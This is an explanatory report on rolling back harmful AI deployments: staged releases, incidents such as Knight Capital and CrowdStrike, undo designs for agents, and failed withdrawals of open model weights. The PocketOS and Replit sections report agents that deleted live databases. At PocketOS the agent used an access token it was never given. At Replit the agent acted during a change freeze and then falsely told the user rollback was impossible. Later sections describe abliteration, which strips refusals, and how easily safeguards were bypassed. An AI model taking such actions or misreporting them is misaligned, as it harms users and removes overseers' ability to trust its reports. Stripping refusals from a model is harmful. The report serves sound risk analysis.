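How much a test before release can reveal depends on where the harm comes from. Gans accepts that laboratory testing works when lab conditions resemble those outside, as they often do for drugs and building materials. A developer can likewise test before release whether a model can design a pathogen. Tests are less useful when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behavior over a longer period. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, adds misinformation, disrupted education and job losses to the harms that are hard to judge without real-world use.

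Learning by doing also requires small harms to appear before large ones, early enough for someone to stop the system. If the catastrophe comes without warning, q is 0. Deploying is then worth −2 at a harm of 100 and −62 at a harm of 400, under either assumption about learning. Gans's reversible case avoids this problem because the regulator can always abandon the technology after one bad period.

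The usefulness of a small trial depends on how likely it is to reveal a harm. If that chance equals the share of users in the trial, as in Gans's model, small trials are nearly useless. With a harm of 100 and no chance to stop the system after the full release, a trial would have to cover more than 60% of users before finding no harm could justify that release. With a harm of 400, it would have to cover more than 90%. But many faults show up in much smaller trials. If a trial on 5% of users would almost certainly expose the danger, the developer gets most of the information while risking about a twentieth of the harm.

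*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, reaches a similar conclusion about the companies' own interests. A pilot makes sense when it teaches the company skills that will still be useful after the current AI models are obsolete. If it would teach little of lasting use and the option value is high, the company should wait.

Even if only use reveals a harm, a developer can sometimes learn about it by waiting, because someone else may deploy first. Gans notes that countries can similarly learn from one another's AI policies, and that such spillovers usually lead to too little experimentation. In a separate commentary, Gans (2024) called for ways to "make AI adoption more reversible". Greater reversibility would strengthen his case for early use.

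### Replies from 2026

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model where a firm learns about a technology by scaling it up and by letting time pass, but can never scale it back down. Some side effects appear only after enough scaling and enough time. The regulator knows less than the firm, and the firm gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does.

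They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale in each period that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Firms are free to stay below the cap. If a firm that is too eager by society's standards still does so, it probably has a good reason, and society benefits from its caution. The speed limit is also the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommended a fixed tax together with a hard limit on experimentation. Neither paper settles how high the limits should be.

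The firm in *Technology Speed Limits* cannot scale down, so its only exit is to stop growing. This assumption fits published weights better than it fits a hosted model with a good exit. The best limit for such a model could be looser.

Waiting can also give researchers time to make the technology safer, an effect that neither Gans nor Acemoglu and Lensman include. In the two-period example with a harm of 400, suppose that we learn nothing by waiting, but research lowers the chance that the system is harmful. Releasing it in the second period is worthwhile only if that chance has fallen from 20% to below about 2.4%, which takes just over three halvings.

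*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how fast such halvings would have to come. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A model creates "state hazard" each month it runs, and moving to a stronger model creates "step hazard". Pausing development prevents new step hazard, but the existing model still creates state hazard.

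In Gan's numerical scenario, which is based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the chance of a catastrophe is 75% if development runs at full speed. To stay within a monthly risk ceiling, safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. No policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured that productivity.

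## Rollbacks in running software: Knight Capital, CrowdStrike and AI agents that deleted databases

Companies that run large software systems routinely stop and roll back faulty versions, usually without outsiders noticing. A few failures were expensive enough to leave detailed public records. At the broker Knight Capital in 2012 and the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, people caused the fault and tried to reverse it. On the coding service Replit in 2025 and at the software company PocketOS in 2026, an AI agent deleted a live database, and the customer had to find out whether anyone could recover the data.

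### Knight Capital: a rollback that spread the fault

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its order router bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for. The firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened that morning in the order that settled its case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

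The router split each customer's order into smaller orders to send to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with nothing to stop it, and did not retest the function. The defect did no harm for seven years because no order switched Power Peg on.

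In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start handling retail investors' orders on 1 August. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which function the router runs. From 27 July, technicians installed the new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time. They missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check their work.

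Installing software in stages is normally a good precaution, because a fault can show up while only a few servers have the new code. Here the staged installation revealed no fault, presumably because orders carrying the flag began to arrive only when the exchange's program started.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts sending staff e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
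| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. The eighth server begins sending small orders without end, and senior staff see a large position building up. |
| The next 45 minutes | Technicians look for the cause while the router stays connected. They remove the new code from the seven servers that have it. |
| About 10:15 a.m. | The orders stop. |

Removing the new code made things worse. Power Peg had been harmless only as long as no order carried its flag. Customers' orders now carried it, and the rollback did not remove it. The seven servers that had been handling these orders correctly began running Power Peg too, so the fault spread from one server to eight. Restoring the previous version of a program is usually safe because that version worked until the change, but here the technicians restored the old software without the inputs it had worked with.

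A halt would have worked where the rollback failed, because Knight could have disconnected the router from the exchanges without knowing what was wrong with it. Disconnecting it would also have cut off genuine orders, and Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to do so. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance.

Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. It was also poor at detecting the problem, even though the first warning came an hour and a half before the harm began. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, the positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. The firm's main monitoring screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build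 an automatic shutdown, because it already had one for some strategies of one trading group.

Knight's losses continued after the router stopped because the firm still had to get out of its unintended positions, about $3.5 billion of shares bought and about $3.15 billion of shares sold. Other investors had also traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

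Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and took a smaller loss of nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

### CrowdStrike: a fix that could not reach the broken machines

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches for attacks from deep inside Windows, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files describing new attack techniques. The company released one of these files for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The faulty file called for a 21st input, but the program on each machine supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory beyond the end of its list and Windows crashed. SecurityWeek reported that CrowdStrike also blamed the lack of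 a specific test.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had received it by then, an average of about 109,000 a minute. If they received it at a steady rate, withdrawing it in half the time would still have left more than four million machines crashed.

All three parts of the time to stop were fairly short, but the corrected file could not reach many of the machines that needed it. It protected machines that were still working, and CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* assured customers that these had "no risk of experiencing this event in the future". A machine that had already crashed usually crashed again as it restarted, before it could download the correction. Some machines managed to download it after several restarts. For many others, someone had to start the machine in a special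 recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted they first had to find its recovery key.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update just over an hour after releasing it, but repairing the damage took ten days. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by the afternoon of 29 July, the number of Windows machines online was about 99% of its level the week before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was nearly complete.

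This was a form of wrong-way risk. CrowdStrike delivered corrections through the same software that the fault had disabled, so the rollback failed on the machines that needed it. A hosted model avoids this problem, but an agent installed on customers' computers is more like Falcon, because a bad update could stop it from receiving the next one.

CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers' machines at once. It has since promised to release such files in stages, beginning with a small group. A staged release would have worked much better here than it did at Knight, because a machine that crashes on receiving a file reveals the problem within minutes. Even so, a first stage covering 1% of the machines that crashed would have taken down about 85,000.

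### PocketOS: backups that only looked deleted

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its production database, which customers were using at the time. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Some reports date the deletion to 25 April, when the company's founder, Crane, made it public. His account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, drew millions of readers.

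By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential did not match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The volume turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds, too little time for a person to halt it, so only a rollback could help.

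Reports differ on what PocketOS lost, mainly because they date from different days. Crane wrote his article on the Saturday, when the newest backup he could recover was three months old. PocketOS had restored its service from that backup, which lacked all bookings and customers added since. People were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* reports this three-month loss.

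Railway recovered the data on the Sunday. In an ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) quoted both chief executives as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said the customer was running again "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full". As far as anyone has reported, PocketOS permanently lost no data, but it did lose about two days, and its customers lost a weekend's normal business.

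The accounts also conflict about the backups. Crane believed they had been deleted with the volume, because Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data center fails, even for customers who haven't asked for them. Its statements leave some doubt about which copy it used.

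Finding out that the data could be recovered took much longer than recovering it. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, he wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. The recovery then took half an hour.

Railway already had a simpler remedy, but only for volumes deleted through its website, as people normally did. Customers had 48 hours to undo those deletions. The agent sent its request to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. With that delay, Crane could have reversed the deletion himself in the first ten minutes.

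One successful recovery is weak evidence that the next will succeed, because a recovery method can work well for the accident its designers had in mind and be useless for a similar one. In a Railway forum thread headed *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had erased a live database asked for the same help and was told that the two cases were "two very different scenarios". This customer had deleted the contents of the database rather than the volume that held it.

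The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's reply when he asked why it had deleted the volume. It lists the rules the agent broke and describes the deletion as a guess. Gizmodo objected that nobody should rely on a chatbot to assign blame. A model writes such an explanation after the event, in reply to an angry question, and the explanation may not describe what led to the deletion. The request that deleted the volume and the token's excessive permissions are much better evidence.

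### Replit: a rollback that the agent called impossible

Replit lets people build software by giving instructions to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying it out when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. He had declared a freeze on all changes, Fortune (2025) reported, and told the agent not to proceed without his approval.

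When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent told him it was impossible because Replit's rollback did not cover databases and every earlier version was gone, according to his posts quoted by LatestLY. He wrote that he tried it anyway and "the rollback did work". Fortune wrote that he recovered the data "manually", which fits his account if it means that he ran the rollback himself.

The agent's answer contradicted Replit's documentation, which, as quoted by The Stack, lists "any database changes" among the things a rollback reverses. According to Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, each checkpoint in a project's history becomes a branch of the database. A branch shares the existing data and stores only later changes, so it is quick to create and takes up little storage. Neon typically retains this history for up to seven days, so a user who believed the agent and came back to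 the problem two weeks later might have found that a rollback had by then become impossible.

Lemkin and Crane both had good reason to think their data was gone when it was not. Crane had seen a misleading screen and an alarming line in the documentation, while Lemkin had received a false statement from the agent that had done the damage. Someone in this position may give up or start rebuilding on top of data they could have restored. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent that reported such a loss. Rehearsing a rollback in advance would be safer still, because people would not have to rely on the agent to tell them whether the data could be restored.

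Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began separating the databases its agent uses for development from those that serve live customers, and promised a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss.

### How engineers build an undo for agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Berkeley, made an early case in *GoEX* for designing agents around undo. They argued that people find it hard to check code or commands before an agent runs them, and much easier to check the result. They therefore proposed letting the agent act first and having a person keep or reverse the outcome. This is only sensible if the reversal works. Where it doesn't, they called for "damage confinement", which means restricting the agent's permissions so that the worst outcome is tolerable.

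The simplest form of undo is a snapshot, a saved copy of a system's whole state. Patil and colleagues used Git, a standard tool that records successive versions of files, to take snapshots of the folders an agent works in. Restoring a snapshot erases everything that has happened since, including changes worth keeping. *EvoUndo* (2026) measured this for agents that modify their own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. In each of 300 tasks, the researchers made one change, then a second, legitimate change, and then tried to undo only the first. Restoring a full snapshot failed all 300 times because it also erased the second change. Snapshots limited to the parts the first change had touched did best, as long as the system had recorded the exact earlier state of those parts and could restore it.

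PocketOS may have had this problem over the weekend when its data was missing. Any bookings customers entered after the company restored its three-month-old backup would have been missing from the data Railway recovered, and someone would have had to copy them across.

A cleaner method is the database transaction. A program makes a group of changes provisionally, and nobody else sees them until the program commits, or confirms, the whole group. If it aborts instead, the database stays as it was. Patil and colleagues offered this as one of two options, and noted that it gives a real guarantee but reduces performance, since other users may have to wait for the transaction to finish. A wait of a few seconds is tolerable, but transactions aren't practical for an agent that works for hours, or for one whose task involves a bank, an airline and an e-mail service that share no database.

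For such tasks, engineers use compensating actions. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, and pairing each with another that counteracts it. If an agent books a flight, charges a card and then finds that no hotel is available, it works back through the completed steps, refunding the card and then canceling the flight. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harmful actions by agents, describes SagaLLM, a system that adapts this approach by having a language model write the compensating actions while it plans the task. If something fails, SagaLLM runs them in reverse order.

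A compensating action, such as a refund, is a new event that does not erase the original one. The refunded customer was still without the money for some days, and may have paid an overdraft charge or missed another bill. When a flight booking is cancelled, the airline may keep a cancellation fee.

The model may also write the wrong compensating action. The Berkeley system reverses sending a Slack message by deleting it, but the delete command may also need the number of messages to delete, and a wrong number would remove other people's messages. For databases and files, the system first tries the action and its reversal on a small mock-up and checks that they cancel out. For outside services, it records whether each reversal worked and uses that record the next time, so that, in the team's words, "we allow the LLM to be wrong at most once". One mistake is acceptable with a chat message but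 could be very costly with a large payment. For applications that need a guarantee, developers can list reversible commands in advance and restrict the agent to them.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these methods in a group of agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. The agents keep a stack of their actions and score how severe the fault is. If an attempted repair leaves the cloud system in a worse state than before, an agent used only for undoing reverses the actions on the stack, starting with the latest, and the other agents try something else. Chen and colleagues reported a success rate at least 1.5 times that of earlier repair agents on two sets of test problems.

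A newer and more realistic test, *SREGym* (2026), ran STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At best, STRATUS fixed 78.5% of the faults, and it took about 13 minutes on average, counting each failed attempt as the full 30 minutes allowed. Cloud repair is unusually well suited to undo because most of the actions are restarts and settings changes on machines the operator owns. The same design would help less with an agent that deals with the public.

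### When the undo itself goes wrong

Undoing something takes further actions, and these can fail too. Suppose an agent orders a refund. The bank pays it, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent sees an error and tries again, and the customer receives the money twice. *UndoBench* (2026), which measures how well agents recover separately from how well they do the task, found severe duplication of this kind when confirmations went missing. The result rests on 5,760 runs but only 12 independent groups of tasks. The main tests used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, so stronger agents may do better.

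The usual remedy is to number each request so that the bank recognizes and ignores repeats. This helps, but *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) found that even when a tool is safe to run twice, the recovery procedure around it can lose an update that the system has already confirmed, or expose a partly restored file.

Undoing actions is even harder when several agents work at once. If one agent books a flight and another moves a meeting to fit it, canceling the booking leaves the meeting at the wrong time. Undoing an agent's actions also requires that the agent has stopped, which was not always true of OpenAI's research agents in the summer of 2026.

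None of these methods is safe if the agent can destroy the means of recovery. The agent at PocketOS did not set out to delete the backups, but they were, or at least appeared to be, in the same volume as the data, so one permission covered both. Crane complained that a copy stored alongside the original is not a real backup. In a larger case in 2024, Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of an Australian fund. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reported that Google's copies in other regions did not prevent the loss, because the deletion applied to them too. The fund kept its data because it had a backup with a different company.

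A backup protects against an agent in the same way, as long as the agent can't reach a password or token that can delete it. The Berkeley team's system stores a user's keys in a vault and releases only the one for the service named in the request, so an agent asked to send a Slack message never gets the key to the user's bank. That would have kept the agent at PocketOS from picking up a token it had not been given. It would not have stopped an agent that legitimately needed Railway from deleting volumes, because Railway's token for managing web addresses could also delete them.

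### Actions that have no undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides what an agent changes into its own context and the outside world. The context is the text and information the agent has accumulated, and an operator can always cut it back to an earlier point. Whether a change to the outside world can be undone depends on the action. Much of the recent engineering concerns restoring the agent's own state. *ChronoMem* (2026) lets a user restore an agent's long-term memory with a plain-language request, but does not try to reverse effects on outside services. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with the files and programs it was working on, and keeps a record of the failed attempt so that the agent can use what it learned.

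The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that 27 of 435 works, about 6%, offered any kind of rollback. Even fewer could reverse an effect outside the system, such as a payment or a deletion.

| Action | Best available remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | Restore the earlier version | Anything people did on the basis of the edited file |
| Deleting a database | Restore a backup the agent could not reach | The outage, and any data newer than the backup |
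| Making a payment | Refund | Fees, and the time without the money |
| Sending a message | Correction or apology | The recipient has read it and may have acted on it |
| Disclosing a password | Change the password | Whatever an intruder did before the change |
| Disclosing personal data | Ask the recipients to delete it | Copies, and everyone who has read them |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that operators sort actions like these before the agent starts, according to whether a later action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all. The agent would need explicit authorization for anything in the last group. This gives up some of the convenience Patil and colleagues wanted, since a person or a written policy has to approve the action in advance. It also depends on sorting actions correctly, and the agent at PocketOS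 mistook its deletion for a minor repair to a test system.

A delay can sometimes replace approval. E-mail services with an "undo send" button hold each message for a few seconds before sending it, just as Railway now holds a deletion for 48 hours. The action can be cancelled at any point during the delay. This works for anything that can wait, if someone checks it in that time.

Leaked information cannot be rolled back. Changing a leaked password makes the old one useless, but there is no similar remedy for a leaked medical history.

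## Released model weights: attempts to take a model back

Developers cannot undo the release of model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model offline, train it further, compress it to fit a smaller computer, merge it with other models and share the result. They can do this without repeating the original training, which outsiders can't easily do because developers usually keep the training data private.

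Most of a developer's safeguards are not included when someone downloads a model's weights. The Chinese company Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 with systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Screening and monitoring normally run on the servers that host a model, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained tendency to refuse, and people have found easy ways to remove that.

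### What a developer can still do

A developer that regrets a release can delete the download page, change the license or send takedown notices. Deleting the page stops downloads from it, but people who already have the files keep them and can upload them again. After its faulty update in 2024, CrowdStrike could at least send a correction to the machines that still worked, because its software regularly connected to the company's servers. A developer has no such connection to downloaded weights and often doesn't know who has a copy.

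Changing a model's license affects only the people who take a copy under the new terms. Many open models come with the Apache 2.0 license, which grants irrevocable rights to anyone who follows its terms. Some developers use more restrictive licenses, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A restrictive license lets the developer sue an identifiable business that breaks its terms, but it is of little use against an anonymous user.

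A takedown notice is a request that a website remove material, usually on copyright grounds. It can work well on a large site whose operator wants to stay within the law. Retrained or compressed versions of a model are harder to remove because their files differ from the original and often have a different name, so a search for exact copies will miss them.

### LLaMA: a limited release that leaked in a week

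On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Researchers at universities, government agencies and other organizations could request access if they agreed to a noncommercial license, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case. Approved applicants received the weights themselves, so Meta's control depended on all of them keeping the files private.

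A week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people downloading a file also send pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Someone also submitted a request for Meta to add the link to its own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Copies soon appeared on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Meta filed takedown requests. GitHub applied one notice, dated 20 March, to a network of 403 repositories, or project folders, because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed its rights as much as the original did (GitHub, 2023). But the notice came more than two weeks after the leak, and GitHub could not remove the copies on BitTorrent.

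In June 2023, two US senators complained to Meta that its vetting of applicants appeared minimal and that anyone in the world could now use the model "without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its license.

### WizardLM-2: withdrawn within hours

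Microsoft reacted much faster the following year. Its researchers published WizardLM-2, another family of language models, on 15 April 2024, according to the model's information page, *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024). Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has to approve each model before publication, after testing whether it can carry out harmful tasks such as creating violent content, according to a press report carried in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The team said it had "accidentally missed" this testing.

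Microsoft deleted the model "a few hours later", according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Press reports do not give an exact time. That was quick, and Microsoft had little reason to hesitate, since hardly anyone could have come to depend on the model. But several people had already downloaded it, and some of them put it back online.

OctoAI, a company that hosted AI models for customers, had started offering WizardLM-2 almost immediately. It was already serving the model when it published the first public test results, from toxicity tests it ran itself, in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. On 23 May, 38 days after the release, a user published *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024), a version of the smallest model altered to stop it from refusing requests. In October 2025 another hosting company was still selling access to the largest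 model through its page *microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b*, and in July 2026 a copy remained on Hugging Face.

The failed withdrawal probably did little damage. WizardLM-2's developers rated its largest model slightly below a November 2023 version of GPT-4, which anyone could already use through OpenAI. But a more dangerous model would have spread just as quickly, and probably faster if people had heard it was dangerous.

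### A takedown in 2026

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a modified copy of GLM-5.3 whose creator advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. This was the closest thing to a withdrawal of an open model that year.

Abliteration removes a model's ability to refuse requests. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. Someone with the weights can remove that part and leave most of the model's other abilities intact. This used to take time and expertise, but recent tools have made it much easier. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

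Hugging Face removed only one of them. In November the same creator was still offering another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 to users who accepted certain conditions. That version reportedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and not others. Its policy bans models designed to break into or disrupt computer systems, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for that. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing refusals, says it merely "turns a model into an answering machine".

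Taking down such copies still has some value, because people who lack the skill or patience to remove the safeguards themselves can use a ready-made version from a popular site. Determined criminals can remove the safeguards on their own, as the security expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone altered its weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with open models, but their figures are consistent with how easily others have altered the model. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and nobody can stop an attacker who runs the model on a private computer from trying again. If attempts succeed independently, ten of them give a 72%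 chance of at least one success.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing a skill before release

A developer that can't take back a model can try to make it less dangerous before publishing it. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. It then measured the effect with its own test of how well a model can exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reported the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

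| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the new skill in place. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57 points over K3, and they reduced that gain by less than 10 points. One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw requires much the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading code closely and testing ideas about it, and Moonshot wanted the model to be good at programming. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company also built the model on the same base as K3 and changed mainly the later training. The cuts therefore presumably left whatever K3 already knew.

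Restoring knowledge that a model lacks is harder than removing its refusals. By 11 November, a week after Moonshot published the weights, the creator of the abliterated GLM-5.3 was advertising an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1. To recover the version that scored 90.5%, someone would have to remove the refusals from K3.1 Pro and also train it on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much retraining data filtering can withstand. They removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to put the knowledge back. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, and the filtering did no visible damage to unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information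 supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents or a search tool can make up for some of the missing knowledge. Filtering may also work better for specialist facts than for a general skill like hacking, which would fit Moonshot's modest result.

### Testing the worst case

A developer can also test how dangerous its own model could become before releasing it, as OpenAI did in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model, with about 120 billion parameters, as dangerous as it could. OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. It also trained the model to solve "capture the flag" hacking exercises, in which players break into a practice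 system to find a hidden piece of text.

Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a much better test for an open release than checking whether the model refuses bad requests, because it assumes that someone will remove the refusals. But it covers only the dangers the testers thought of and the methods they had in 2025. The weights will still be available when attackers have better training methods, cheaper computing power and better tools to connect to the model. A hosted model that passes a test today can be tested again next year and withdrawn if it fails. Researchers could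 also retest gpt-oss, but nobody could withdraw the copies already in circulation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) covers the unsolved problems in this area.

### Publishing in stages

A developer that hosts a model for a while before publishing its weights can still cancel the release during that time, which gives it some of the value of waiting. Moonshot, for example, made K3.1 Pro available through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, so it had 12 days in which it could still cancel their release (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

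Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. It spent two weeks evaluating the model with vetted security partners before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed no Chinese lab had publicly given this reason for a delay before.

Two weeks was too short for the most thorough outside checks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking skills on 17 September, and Fasano and colleagues published theirs on 29 September. By then, anyone could download the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified the weights once they were public.

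A hosted trial also shows only how people use a model while the company can filter requests and close accounts. Once the weights are published, people can use the model without those restrictions. If the developer first gives the weights to selected people, as with LLaMA, it can stop a wider release only until one of them leaks the files.

### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights can point out that the same permanence protects users. A company that builds its products on a hosted model can lose it whenever the provider changes its terms, raises its price or shuts it down, but can keep using a model if it has its own copy of the weights. Open weights can also relieve a shortage of capacity. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had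 run out of computing power. After the weights were released, other companies could run the model on their own machines.

Open models typically cost less, and users can adapt them and keep private data in-house. They also help prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute called this the clearest argument for openness in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Outside researchers can also study an open model's internals and run experiments that a hosted service would block.

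Open weights also have security benefits. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to use leading commercial models to analyze its logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It used the open model GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A filter that can't tell defenders from attackers will sometimes block defenders, who may have little time to argue with the provider. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, also offered to use one of its models to scan open-source projects for flaws.

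### Marginal risk

Defenders of openness also argue that critics compare open models with the wrong alternative. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They proposed that analysts start with a specific threat and assess how serious it is without open models and how well existing defenses work, before looking for evidence that open models make it worse. A fraudulent e-mail written by an open model, for example, still has to get past the same spam filters as one written by a person. Analysts would also consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state their assumptions.

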